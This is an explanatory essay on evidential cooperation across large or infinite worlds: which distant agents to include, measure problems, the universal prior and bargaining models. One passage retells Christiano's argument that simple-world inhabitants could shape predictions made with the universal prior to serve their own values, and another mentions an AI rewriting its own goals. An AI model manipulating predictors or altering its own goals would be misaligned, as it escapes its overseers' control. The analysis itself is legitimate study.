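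### DiGiovanni's objection and the general commitment

DiGiovanni bases his doubts about correlation between agents with different values on a model of how agents make decisions. He applies these doubts to humans and early AIs, and thinks they probably extend to advanced superintelligences. If so, leaving ECL to wiser successors would not help much, because they would also have few partners with different values.

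Shared values could greatly affect how correlated agents' decisions are if agents decide by looking closely at what an act would make them give up. For example, the suffering reducer and the art lover could each help the other while giving up little, and both may accept ECL in general. But when the suffering reducer thinks about building a happy society, she pictures the people whose suffering she will not relieve. Another suffering reducer in her position would picture the same thing, whereas the art lover has to think about paintings that nobody will make. One of them might therefore refuse because of a consideration that never occurs to the other.

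ECL supporters' best reply is the general commitment Chi and Aldred propose. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a companion piece that answers common objections, they are optimistic that such a commitment is possible, that many different agents will think of it, and that all agents are in a reasonably similar position when they decide whether to make it. If they are right, the suffering reducer and the art lover would face the same decision.

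However, a person can intend to help without making sure that her future self will. Suppose a woman makes the commitment today, and next year she has a chance to do something that is much better for a wide range of values than for her own. If she does it, that new decision is evidence about what similar agents do in similar situations, but it may not be evidence about who made the general commitment a year earlier.

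She could try to bind herself more firmly, perhaps by living among people with other values until she came to share them. But that would be a drastic step to base on a difficult philosophical argument she might later reject. Her choice would also depend on the details of her life, so few distant agents would face a similar one.

An AI that could rewrite its own goals might find such a commitment easier. It could adopt the compromise and add a condition that restored its old goals if it found a mistake in the argument. Agents with this ability might therefore be better partners for one another than for humans, who lack it and could be poor partners for them.

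### Who belongs on each view?

These disagreements lead to quite different lists of participants. The third column of the table shows roughly how much others must gain for each unit we give up, which is 1 divided by the ratio.

| View | Ratio | Gain needed | Who belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the argument is nearly enough | Close to 1 | Just over 1 | Any agent that reasons this way, including misaligned AIs |
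| Finnveden's estimates | At least 10% for other humans, probably under 50% for aliens, and probably lower for AIs | At most about 10 for other humans, and probably more than 2 for aliens | Mainly evolved agents and AIs that share their values |
| Buhler's and DiGiovanni's doubts | Close to 0 | More than we could usually provide | Almost nobody whose values differ from ours |

If understanding the argument for superrational cooperation is nearly enough for an agent to be included, then whether it evolved or was designed is a poor guide to whether we should include it. A species much like us that never adopted superrationality would be a worse partner than a machine that did. If Buhler and DiGiovanni are right, most evolved and designed agents would fall outside the compromise, so "aliens" and "AIs" are far too broad as categories.

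Someone who is unsure can average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the ratio for aliens is one half and a 70% chance that it is practically zero, and that her correlation with agents who share her values is the same in both cases. The average ratio is then 15%, so she should help aliens whenever they would gain more than about seven times what she gives up. In Oesterheld's example of the two women, each gained a hundred times what the other gave up. But he invented those figures, and nobody knows how common such opportunities are.

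## When would exotic regions change what we should do?

Exotic agents, and evolved agents in exotic regions, probably reason less like us than ordinary aliens do. But they might be so common or powerful that we should change our plans to account for them.

### Comparing the gain with the cost

Suppose we are thinking of adding a class of agents to the compromise. We could gain the help of its members. Our main loss, as for Finnveden's paperclip lovers, is what distant agents who share our values give up when they include the class too. Including the class pays when

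(correlation with the class) × (measure of the class) × (what each member can do for our values)

is greater than

(correlation with agents who share our values) × (measure of those agents) × (what inclusion costs each of them)

Measure takes the place of number because there may be infinitely many agents of each kind.

Nobody has estimated these quantities, so the following figures are only an illustration. Let the correlation be 0.01 with the class and 0.5 with agents who share our values. Each member of the class can do 1 unit of good by our values, and inclusion costs each agent on our side 0.01 units. If m is the measure of the class divided by the measure of agents who share our values, inclusion pays when

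0.01 × m × 1 > 0.5 × 0.01

This means that m must be more than 0.5, so the class must have more than half the measure of agents who share our values, even though each member would give us 100 times what each agent on our side gives up. If the class is rarer, each member must give us more.

| Measure of the class, relative to agents who share our values | Each member must do more than |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 unit |
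| 1/100 | 50 units |
| 1/1,000,000 | 500,000 units |
| 1/1,000,000,000,000 | 500 billion units |

These thresholds are slightly too low because, as Gloor has pointed out, participants who already help us would devote fewer resources to us once they had more values to serve.

### When helping costs almost nothing

The 0.01 units we give up isn't a fixed amount. We could give a rare class much less, and its members might still welcome the arrangement because there would be so many of us for each of them.

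Imagine that every agent controls a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and that there are a million agents with our values for each member of an exotic class. Each side can do 100 times as much for the other's values as it gives up of its own, like the suffering reducer and the art lover. Both sides have the same correlations as before, 0.01 with the other side and 0.5 with their own. Each agent with our values gives up 100 stars, and each exotic agent gives up 100 million. If we count in units of what a star is worth to an agent who uses it for her own values, the expected changes are:

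| | Gain from the other side | Loss from one's own side |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent with our values | 0.01 × 1/1,000,000 × 100 million × 100 = 100 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| Each exotic agent | 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 100 × 100 = 100 million | 0.5 × 100 million = 50 million |

Both sides gain twice what they lose. To see when such a deal exists, suppose that each agent on our side gives up x, which is worth Ax to the exotic agents, and each exotic agent gives up y, which is worth By to us. The two sides gain if

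0.01 × m × By > 0.5 × x

0.01 × Ax > 0.5 × m × y

Multiplying these together cancels m, x and y, and leaves A × B > (0.5/0.01)² = 2,500. In the example, A × B is 100 × 100 = 10,000. The rarity of the class therefore determines how much we should contribute, which here is one star in every billion, but not whether a deal is possible.

In practice, that is hardly any change. The deal also requires both sides to have similar estimates of how rare exotic agents are, and we would need to know what to do with the 100 stars. If finding out what the class wanted used up another 200 stars for each agent on our side, the expected loss would rise to 150 and we would do better to leave the class out. We could not find out what the ruler with no history wants, even if playing her music took few resources.

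### Regions with far more resources

A partner might be able to do 500,000 times as much for us. Some civilizations might never leave their own galaxy while others spread through a million. Under different physical laws, space might expand more slowly and leave more matter within reach, or computers might need far less energy.

But the good that a civilization does for us may not grow in proportion to its resources. If it grew with the square root of resources, as in the example of the queen's paperclips, a partner would need 250 billion (500,000²) times the resources to do 500,000 times as much good. For some people's values, no amount of resources would be enough. For example, a woman who cares only about creatures with human bodies gains nothing from a vast region where such bodies can't exist, unless she also cares about simulated humans.

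A rich region would change which values we should help only if something about it made its inhabitants want different things, for instance if large brains could evolve there only in solitary animals. Suppose its inhabitants have only a millionth of the measure of agents in ordinary regions, but each can do a million times as much. The region then matters as much as all the ordinary ones together. But if its inhabitants evolved and hold the same mixture of values as agents elsewhere, those who share our values are also a million times as powerful, so the balance between our values and others stays the same. We would have more reason to take ECL seriously, but no reason to change which values we help.

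### Comparing infinite numbers of agents

Whether an exotic class is rare depends on how we compare infinite numbers, a problem cosmologists face in the theory of eternal inflation. In this theory, inflation stops in some patches of space, which become bubble universes like ours, but it continues forever between them, so new bubbles never stop forming.

Cosmologists want to know how likely an observer is to live in one kind of bubble rather than another. According to *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022), the relative probability of two types of event is usually defined as the ratio of the number of times each happens. In eternal inflation both numbers are infinite, so the ratio is undefined until someone specifies a way of counting, called a measure. The difficulty of choosing a measure is known as the measure problem.

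Counting whole numbers shows why the rule matters. If you count 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of the numbers you pass are even. If you instead take two odd numbers and then one even number, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, every whole number still appears exactly once, but only a third of those you pass are even. Likewise, two physicists could agree on everything an infinite universe contains but disagree on whether most of its agents are exotic if they used different rules.

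One common approach is to count everything that happens before a cutoff time, calculate the ratio, and see what it approaches as the cutoff moves later. But relativity doesn't define a single time for the whole universe. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) warns that the results can depend crucially on which time variable is used.

*Quantum Mechanics, Gravity, and the Multiverse* (2012) explains the problem with the simplest kind of cutoff. The number of new universes grows so quickly that nearly all of them are very young whenever you stop counting. Suppose the number of new universes rose tenfold every million years, and one kind of agent took 10 million years longer to appear than another. If the two kinds were otherwise equally common, the quicker kind would outnumber the slower kind by 10^10 to one at any cutoff. A measure that uses this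 cutoff could give enormous weight to exotic agents who formed sooner because they didn't have to evolve.

However, it would also predict that we should find ourselves in a younger universe than we do. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) describes some cutoffs under which universes just one second younger than ours are far more numerous, and others under which Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber observers like us. It concludes that we can't trust any prediction from a method with such consequences. We may therefore already have reason to reject the measures that would give exotic agents the most weight.

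The fact that we evolved might also help us choose between measures. Suppose 99.9% of agents are exotic on one measure and 50% are exotic on another. If we may think of ourselves as a random draw from all agents, the chance that we evolved is 0.1% on the first measure and 50% on the second, so our having evolved would favour the second by 500 to 1. Philosophers dispute whether we may reason this way. The argument also concerns only the number of agents, so it would not count against a measure on which a few exotic agents controlled most of the resources.

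A large measure of exotic regions doesn't imply a large measure of exotic agents. Life may form mainly in bubbles where empty space contains very little energy, which *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* discusses as a possible explanation for the small value we observe. Suppose exotic bubbles were a million times as common as bubbles like ours, but only one in a billion of them contained agents, while every bubble like ours did. Bubbles like ours would then be a thousand times as common as exotic bubbles with agents.

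*Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* treats different solutions to the measure problem as different choices of prior probabilities. It adds that even if physics gave us an unambiguous measure, we would need a further assumption to get from what the universe contains to what we should expect to see. ECL requires another step, from what exists to how much weight we should give it in our decisions, so solving the measure problem would not be enough to tell us how much an exotic civilization should count.

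### Simple worlds with vast amounts of computation

Another way to give weights to worlds is to favour those with short descriptions. The Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, does this for predictions. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives each one a weight proportional to

2^(−L)

where L is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program that is 20 bits shorter than another gets about a million times as much.

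The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that doing something more times can take a shorter program, because some large numbers are easier to specify than smaller ones. For example, 10^100 takes fewer symbols to write than 7,482,913,656. A short program could describe a world with simple laws, run it for an immense time and give its inhabitants far more computation than our world could ever perform. If we used the universal prior to weight worlds, such a world could have both a high measure and enormous resources.

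The essay uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, to estimate how short the description of an inhabited world might be. In its rough estimate, the rules, a starting pattern that would lead to intelligent life and a way of reading off the results might need about 16 bytes in total. Its range for a world with goal-directed inhabitants is 10 to 1,000 bytes. Both figures are guesses, and nobody has seen intelligent life arise in the Game of Life.

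The argument that such inhabitants might matter to us goes back to a 2016 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He later retold it as a story in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critical reply by Michael Cohen. In the story, a civilization discovers that its entire physics is a very simple program. Its members conclude that they may exist mainly in the thoughts of someone elsewhere who is using the universal prior to make predictions. They spend a tiny fraction of their resources working out which features of their world such a person would read as output, then arrange those features so that the resulting predictions serve the civilization's values.

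Cohen objects that the inhabitants cannot know how their world produces output. For every program in which an event writes a 1, there is an equally likely program in which the same event writes a 0, and nothing inside the world can reveal which one they live in. Christiano replies that they only have to do better than a camera on Earth that somebody built without considering the underlying program, which doesn't require certainty, and that they can try many kinds of output at once.

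ECL doesn't depend on who is right about this. It only requires that the inhabitants of simple worlds have some weight, reason as we do and can do things we value in their own world, even if they don't control our predictions. But a good rule for making predictions may not be a good rule for deciding how much distant worlds matter, and using this one for that purpose has two problems.

The first is that the length of a program depends on the language. The shortest programs for the Game of Life that the essay mentions take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes in different languages. The gap between the shortest and longest is 90 bytes, or 720 bits, which is a factor of about 10^216 in weight. Most of this might disappear in a comparison between worlds, because a wordy language makes the description of every world longer. But if just 3 bytes of the gap were specific to the Game of Life, its weight relative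 to other worlds would change by a factor of nearly 17 million, enough to turn a relative measure of one in a million into about 17.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes the same dependence and the standard reply that priors based on different languages converge as more data come in. Convergence helps with predicting the weather, because more data will arrive tomorrow. But we will never receive data from a world beyond our reach, so people who start with different languages may disagree forever about how much its inhabitants count.

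The second problem is whether a world should count for more because it contains more agents. Some people who favor the universal prior also apply it to an agent's position, so that an agent has less weight if it takes a longer program to pick her out. Picking one agent from a million equally hard to find takes about 20 bits, so each has about a millionth of the weight of an agent alone in an equally simple world, and all million together have about the same weight as that one agent. On this version, adding agents to a world adds little to its importance, and a vast simple world loses much of its apparent advantage. Resources might still count if each agent had more of them.

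Even if simple worlds dominate, their inhabitants may have evolved, as we did. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* predicts evolution in many such worlds because it is a fairly simple regularity. A short program can produce a complicated mind by specifying simple laws and letting selection work. A world that begins with a ruler already on her throne has to include a description of her mind. If that description took one megabyte that no shorter program could generate, her world's weight would fall by a factor of 2^8,000,000. Weighting worlds by simplicity therefore makes exotic regions more important but greatly reduces the weight of agents with no history.

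### Many exotic kinds at once

There might be a great many kinds of agents that each have a measure of one in a million. In the first comparison, 500,000 such kinds would together have half the measure of agents who share our values, which is enough to reach the threshold.

But whether we can add these kinds together depends on what they want. If each kind wants something different, we have to give up 0.01 units for each one. The expected gain from a kind is 0.01 × 1/1,000,000 × 1, or one hundred-millionth of a unit, and the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. With twice as many kinds, both totals double and we still expect to lose. We expect to gain only if we can serve more than 500,000 kinds with a single act that gives up the same 0.01 units. Designing AIs that cooperate with many different values might be such an act.

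Some exotic agents' wishes will also conflict. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a hundred universes with equal influence over a decision and different preferences about it, and suggests that each could act with 1% probability instead of letting their efforts cancel. Similarly, if several exotic agents each want a whole galaxy, we could choose one of them at random to receive it. The galaxy would then be useful to somebody, but we would still have given up all of it.

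### If every possible world exists

Modal realism, the view that every possible world is real, seems to offer the largest supply of exotic agents. Oesterheld warns that it may also make our choices pointless. If everything possible happens in some world, it will happen whatever we do, so no act seems better than another. For every world where the suffering reducer builds a happy society, there is another where someone exactly like her refuses, and her choice can't change which worlds exist.

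One response is to give some worlds more weight than others. Suppose worlds with simple laws have most of the weight, and people like her all make the same choice in those worlds because the same laws and the same kind of history produce it. She doesn't know what that choice is until she decides. If she helps, she learns that people like her help in the worlds with the most weight, and if she refuses, she learns that they refuse. Worlds where her counterpart does something different for no reason still exist, but they need longer descriptions and so have less weight. Her decision can then be good or bad news even though every world is real.

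Modal realism gives us no reason to help exotic agents or anyone else unless we use such weights. Once we do, existing is not enough to make exotic agents important, and their importance again depends on how we choose the measure.

### If the total is already infinite

A similar difficulty arises in a single infinite universe. Oesterheld's calculations assume a finite number of agents, and he acknowledges that infinities severely complicate them. If infinitely many agents decide as we do, our choice is evidence about an infinite amount of value, even though each agent affects only a finite amount. He isn't sure whether this makes the problem harder or is a step towards solving it.

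In an example from Chi and Aldred, there are infinitely many copies of you. Your values gain infinitely many dollars whether each copy gains $1 or $2, and standard arithmetic for infinite sets treats the two totals as equal. It would therefore make no difference whether every copy defected and got $1 or cooperated and got $10.

They mention three families of proposals that would restore the difference, though they consider none fully satisfactory. Each would treat exotic regions differently.

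| Proposal | Why $10 each beats $1 each | What it would mean for exotic regions |
|---|---|---|
| Compare totals inside a region that keeps growing | With N copies inside, $10 × N is always more than $1 × N | A region that grows outward from us never reaches a universe with no spatial link to ours |
| Give less weight to agents who need longer descriptions | The weights can add up to a finite number, so the totals are finite too | Simple regions count for a lot and complicated ones for very little |
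| Use a number system with infinite numbers of different sizes | Ten times an infinite number is larger than that number | We still have to decide how many exotic agents there are for each ordinary one |

Oesterheld expects a good theory of infinite ethics to preserve most of the conclusions we would draw in a finite world. This is reasonable for simple comparisons, such as $10 for every copy against $1 for every copy, on which all three proposals agree. We have less reason to expect it for exotic regions, because whether to include them depends on the ratio between two infinite classes, and the proposals can give quite different ratios.

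### Is it prudent to bet on exotic regions?

We might not need to settle these questions if the stakes were high enough, as in Oesterheld's prudential argument for acting as though the universe is large. Suppose that cooperating leaves you 1,000 units better off if the universe is large and 1 unit worse off if it is small. At a 50% chance of each, your expected gain is

0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1 = 499.5 units

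Even if you thought there was only a 1% chance of a large universe, you could expect to gain about 9 units.

To apply the same reasoning to exotic regions, suppose an exotic class has 10,000 times the measure of agents who share our values if a certain theory is true, and doesn't exist if the theory is false. If we give the theory a 1% chance of being true, the expected relative measure of the class is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, which is 200 times the threshold of one half. If we give it a chance of one in 10,000, the expected relative measure is 1, which is still twice the threshold.

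This case for including the class assumes that we know which exotic class to bet on. A large universe mostly adds agents of kinds we already know something about, and it gives us a reason to do something definite, such as relieving suffering. But if two equally likely theories about exotic regions favour agents who want opposite things, the high stakes cancel out, as with the rulers who want music and silence. The prudential argument supports paying attention to exotic regions only if we have some reason to think one theory about their inhabitants is more likely than its rivals.

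A more general objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous stakes shouldn't decide what we do. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magical powers to do an astronomical amount of good in return. However small a chance you give his story, he can promise enough good to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile in expectation. Most people think something is wrong with a way of making decisions that requires us to hand it over.

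Oesterheld argues that ECL usually isn't like this, although it too multiplies small probabilities by large numbers. He compares it to a box of a million balls. If each ball independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, if each of a million agents has a small, independent chance of helping because you do, some of them almost certainly will.

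| A million agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping because you do | Expected number who help | Chance that nobody helps |
|---|---|---|
| The chances are independent | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| Either all of them help or none do | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Chi and Aldred make the same distinction, and accept that the worry about Pascal's mugging applies when our influence on different agents is all or nothing. A bet on an exotic region is largely all or nothing. If the theory that puts powerful civilizations there is false, those civilizations don't exist and can't help us, so raising the number the theory predicts doesn't make us any more likely to gain something.

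The universal prior can make the problem worse. Lengthening a program by 10 bits reduces its weight by a factor of 1,024, but those bits may be enough to specify a world with vastly more than 1,024 times the resources. If what we stand to gain grows with those resources, the gains can increase faster than the probabilities fall as descriptions get longer. The expected value then has no definite size, and the decision could depend mostly on whichever exotic world we thought of last.

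You could avoid this by holding that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, so beyond some point extra resources hardly matter. Or you could ignore any theory whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in a million. But the threshold can give different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. If a million rival theories each had a one in two million chance of being true, you would ignore them all, despite a 50% chance that one of them is true. It would be more sensible to apply the threshold to the whole group when a single act would be good on all the theories, and to each theory separately when they recommend different acts.

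None of this justifies ignoring an exotic class of agents that has, say, a 10% chance of controlling most resources and wants something we can identify. Someone who refuses to bet on a one-in-a-billion chance can consistently bet on a one-in-ten chance. But nobody has yet described a class of agents with neither evolved nor designed values for which we have good evidence of such a chance or of what the agents want.

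## Does including more kinds of agents bring larger gains?

Every kind of agent we add to the compromise brings new helpers, but also new values to serve, and somebody has to work out what those values require.

### Why a longer list need not bring more help

In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a 2018 Center on Long-Term Risk post about practical rules for cooperation, Lukas Gloor argues against including everyone. He points out that other agents who cooperate with us give our priorities only a share of their attention and resources, and that this share shrinks as they take more values into account.

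For example, suppose 1,000 agents hold each set of values, and each agent divides one unit of effort equally among all the values on the list.

| Sets of values on the list | Agents taking part | Share each gives to your values | Total for your values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 1/3 | 1,000 units |
| 300 | 300,000 | 1/300 | 1,000 units |

Your values get 1,000 units either way. They would also get 1,000 units if the agents who share them ignored everyone else, so adding participants brings no gain by itself.

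Gloor thinks the gains come from shared priorities and comparative advantage. A shared priority is a project that several value systems consider good, even if none of them ranks it first. Holders of values A, B, C and D might work on one such project, holders of E, F, G and H on another, and holders of A, F and H on a third. Comparative advantage matters when someone is unusually well placed to help a value system that few others could help. Neither source of gains requires everyone to consider everyone else's values.

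Considering more values also takes time. Gloor notes that you can work out how best to help more quickly when choosing among three value systems than among three hundred. Suppose you have 300 hours a year for helping others, and need 10 hours to learn what each value system requires. Learning about three systems would leave you 270 hours for helping, while learning about 30 would take all 300.

Participants could avoid much of this by dividing the work. If each studied one value system picked at random, she would spend 10 hours learning and 290 helping, however long the list was. Study time is therefore a fairly weak reason to leave out values just because there are many of them, but a much stronger reason to leave out values that we could not work out in any reasonable amount of time.

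Gloor accepts that including everyone would be best for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner could consider every value system in every situation and notice whenever it was well placed to help an obscure one. People have to use simpler rules, which will miss some of these opportunities.

Gloor also argues that if ECL worked, our decisions would matter on a vastly larger scale, but this wider influence would be counterbalanced by the larger number of values we would have to serve. He therefore doesn't think the scale alone is a reason to bet on ECL.

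In a note to the post, Oesterheld describes a related bet that he thinks does work. Suppose your decisions correlate, on one theory, only with those of 10 agents who share your values and, on another, with those of a million agents who share your values and 200,000 who don't. As in his argument for acting as though the universe is large, you should act mostly as though the second theory is true. You would then have some partners with different values, but the bet depends on the number of agents who share yours.

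### Starting with the values found on Earth

Gloor recommends that people mostly limit the compromise to value systems they know well. He regards this familiarity as a comparative advantage in itself.

He offers a practical proposal, which he describes as very sketchy. Its main steps are:

1. List only value systems that we can observe on Earth. Give each one a weight based on how many of its supporters are seriously interested in ECL and how influential they are.
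2. Make the weights more equal where they reflect accidents of history, such as which people happened to discuss the idea first. Surveys of moral intuitions could help with this.
3. Find out which projects each value system would benefit from most, for example by asking its supporters.
4. Use a random procedure to decide whether to study an unfamiliar value system, with a higher chance for more common ones.
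5. Avoid projects that set value systems against one another, and favour those that many of them like. Give extra weight to any value system that loses a lot from these changes.
6. Do whatever you are best placed to do compared with other people interested in ECL.

Gloor also suggests spending an hour each month thinking about how to help one value system picked at random. Such small efforts have sharply diminishing returns, so the first few may achieve a lot.

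Under this proposal, we would help people even if their decisions don't correlate with ours, and Gloor doubts that Earth is large enough to contain many agents whose decisions do. We would help our neighbours because agents elsewhere who reason as we do are deciding whether to help theirs. A person who cheated her neighbours might gain something here, but she would have to expect similar agents elsewhere to neglect her values.

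If we mostly help the value systems we know, we should expect civilizations with very strange values to mostly help the ones they know. For example, solitary, egg-laying creatures who disagree among themselves about what matters would serve the various values found on their planet and ignore ours. Gloor thinks this sounds reasonable and efficient. The egg-layers know as little about us as we know about them, so they would often fail if they tried to help us. Agents on planets where some people hold values like ours could help us much better.

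The rule gives up some easy gains. The egg-layers might be able to prevent much suffering in their region with little effort, and they wouldn't need to know anything about humans to guess that someone elsewhere would be glad. Gloor allows for such cases. He thinks we should include any value system from which we expect large gains, because agents who reason like us will then choose equally valuable partners.

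The list also contains little information about designed agents. It would include them only to the extent that we can observe what designed agents on Earth want, and distant ones may want something quite different.

Gloor wrote the post for internal discussion, calls it half-baked, and is not convinced that ECL should strongly influence what we do.

### How Treutlein models a compromise

Treutlein's mathematical model makes some of these questions more precise by treating ECL as a bargaining problem. Distant agents must settle on a compromise without actually bargaining, and they are more likely to settle on the same one if it follows from a few plausible principles that each of them could discover.

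Each player in the model represents a civilization and has a type, which consists of its values and its circumstances. A player knows her own type but has only probabilities for the types of the others. Let p(s|t) be the chance that a player of type t gives to another player being of type s. Let u(s,t) be the amount of good that a player of type s does by the values of type t. If there are n players, a player of type t can expect

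u(t,t) + (n − 1) × [the sum of p(s|t) × u(s,t) over every type s]

The first term is what she does for her own values. When n is large, this term hardly matters, and the total depends almost entirely on how common she thinks each type is and how much its members do for her. In a simple version of the model, Treutlein shows that doubting whether a type reasons as we do has the same effect as believing the type is rarer.

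To choose a compromise, Treutlein favours the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the possible outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each player would get without a compromise. If two players could gain either 1 and 6 or 3 and 3, it would select the second outcome, because 3 × 3 is more than 1 × 6. Treutlein prefers this to rescaling everyone's utilities and adding them up, because he finds that a common way of rescaling can leave a player worse off than she would be without a compromise.

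He uses the solution to study how much two types gain when each thinks that most other players are of its own type. In one case, the value of resources grows with their square root. In another, it grows with their logarithm, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. His formulas give the following gains over having no compromise, assuming a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case:

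| Chance each type gives to another player being of the other type | Gain with square roots | Gain with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

If value grows with the square root of the resources spent, the gains almost disappear once each type thinks the other is rare. Even a small effort to understand the other type might then use up more than the compromise produces. If value grows logarithmically, helping a type that seems rare can still be worthwhile, because the first few resources spent on a set of values do a lot of good.

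The gains are larger if both types agree about which one is rarer. In another of Treutlein's examples with similarly diminishing returns, everybody thinks that three quarters of players are of the first type. The first type then gains about 23% and the rarer type about 56%. In the model, all players start from the same probabilities before learning their own types. Treutlein considers this assumption unrealistic, at least for humans. He also says it is unclear what would happen with as many types as players, which might be the case if we kept dividing agents into narrower kinds.

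### When would a subgroup do better by itself?

In a bargaining problem, either everyone accepts the compromise or nobody cooperates. But some distant agents could instead serve only one another's values. Treutlein therefore asks when a compromise is stable, meaning that no subgroup could make all of its members better off by acting on its own. Game theorists call the set of stable outcomes the core. He studies this for players who know one another's values and options.

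In his first example, each of three players can get 3 units alone. Players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by helping each other. They can also help player 3, but player 3 would have to give up its own 3 units to give them half a unit each.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Players 1 and 2 help only each other | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |

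The Nash solution is unstable because players 1 and 2 would both do better by leaving out player 3 and helping only each other, which is a stable outcome. The same problem could arise in ECL if evolved and designed agents could help each other a lot but an exotic agent could do little for either.

Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists under two assumptions. One is that each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the players, as it is for a total utilitarian.

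The second assumption is that a subgroup considering leaving expects each outsider to do whatever is worst for the subgroup's members, among acts that could be part of a Pareto-optimal arrangement for the outsider's own group. An outsider might act alone or form a compromise with any other group. An arrangement is Pareto optimal for a group if no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. Limiting outsiders to such acts rules out threats, in which outsiders harm the subgroup at their own expense.

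The theorem does not imply that everyone gains from a stable outcome. In the first example, player 3 gets 3 units in the stable outcome, the same as if nobody cooperated.

The theorem also fails if subgroups expect outsiders to pursue only their own values, as they would without ECL. Treutlein shows this with another example, in which player 3 benefits from what players 1 and 2 do for themselves.

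| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Players 1 and 2 help only each other | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| All three cooperate | 6 | 6 | 17 |

Everyone prefers the last row to the first. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by themselves, and player 3 expects to get 15 if it refuses to cooperate. Since no possible outcome gives them 8, 8 and 15, no outcome is stable.

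Treutlein concludes that the outcome without cooperation may be the wrong disagreement point. He suggests using the most each player could get alone if the others responded in the worst way his theorem allows, which is 5 for each player in this example. But the product of the gains is then largest when the players get 7, 7 and 11, and players 1 and 2 could still get 8 each by leaving. So this change doesn't make the Nash solution stable here, even though a stable outcome exists. It remains an open question how to choose a stable solution in general.

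### An example with evolved, designed and exotic agents

The following constructed example includes the effort of finding out what a partner wants, which Treutlein's examples leave out. Let A be an evolved agent, B a designed agent and X an exotic agent. For simplicity, suppose they can divide their gains like money, although agents in separate regions could not really do this.

| Who cooperates | Total they get |
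|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 each |
| A and B | 4 |
| A and X, or B and X | 2 |
| All three | 5 |

X adds 1 to any group it joins, the same amount it would have alone. In a stable division, X therefore gets 1 while A and B share 4. The Nash solution would divide the gains equally, giving each agent about 1.67. A and B would then have only 3.33 between them, so they would do better to leave.

Now suppose working out what X wants uses up 0.2 of the total. The three agents then have only 4.8 to divide. X can get 1 alone, so it will not accept less. That leaves at most 3.8 for A and B, who can get 4 by cooperating without X.

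Leaving X out does not harm it, because it still gets 1. This differs from Finnveden's example of the three buttons, where two people gained at the expense of the third. Here the total is 5 if A and B leave X out and 4.8 if they include it. If the agents had to choose a policy before learning which of them would be X, they would choose to leave X out, because each could expect about 1.67 from that policy and 1.6 from including X.

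The answer changes if X brings something extra. Suppose all three together could get 6 instead of 5. After paying 0.2 to understand X, they would have 5.8, and could give 1.4 to X and 2.2 each to A and B. Everyone would then do better than if A and B cooperated without X. In general, adding an agent to a group increases the total only if

(total with the agent) − (total without it) − (what it would get alone)

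is greater than the cost of understanding it. The left-hand side is 0 in the original example and 1 in this one.

This calculation does not include X's origin, so a designed agent that added nothing would also be a poor addition, and an exotic agent with simple wishes might be a good one. But exotic agents will often take more effort to understand, since we can infer little from their origins.

### Is a short list self-serving?

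Anyone who would rather not help strangers has a motive to accept arguments for including only a few kinds of agents. Gloor warns against "superrationalizing", which is misjudging which rule you are following. You might believe you chose a rule because it is best for everyone, when you chose it because it favours your own values. Agents with other values who choose in the same way will adopt rules that favour theirs, so you won't get the help you expected.

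He illustrates this with two imaginary value systems. Most participants already like the projects that Straightforwardists like, while few like those that Complicatedists like. A Straightforwardist might decide that everyone can simply support whatever is popular, without thinking hard about other people's values. She hopes others will be equally careless, since this would benefit her. But carelessness appeals to her only because her values are popular, and agents with unpopular values have no such reason to favor it.

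A Complicatedist can make the opposite mistake. She might worry that others will overlook her values, devote most of her effort to an even rarer group, the Supercomplicatedists, and expect everyone else to take the same care with minorities. But her concern for minorities comes from belonging to one, so it is poor evidence about what the majority will do.

She might also support a popular project that does nothing for her own values, trusting that other agents will be conscientious enough to help her in return. Gloor thinks this is risky if she never checks whether she is well placed to help some rare value system herself. She would then be relying on others to make an effort she doesn't make.

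The reason for leaving an agent out therefore matters more than the length of the list. Suppose our rule is to leave out agents when the effort of understanding them would outweigh any gains from cooperating with them. If the egg-layers follow the same rule, they may leave us out, but we lose little because they would have struggled to help us. If we instead leave out agents whenever we would rather keep the resources, we can expect to lose help that others could easily have given us.

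It can be hard to tell which rule we are following. One warning sign would be that we exclude aliens because we know too little about them, but also exclude people on Earth whose values we understand and dislike. Gloor's proposal partly guards against this because it includes every value system we can observe on Earth and gives extra weight to those that lose out. His random procedures help only if people are committed to following them, even when the dice select a very unpopular view to study.

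Gloor tentatively suggests that projects that several value systems already favour are safer, because there are fewer ways to deceive yourself about them. But they do less for people with unusual values. He also hopes that if people sincerely look for the rule that is best for everyone, their remaining mistakes will be as likely to give a value system too much weight as too little. This seems optimistic, since a sincere person can still favour her own values without noticing.

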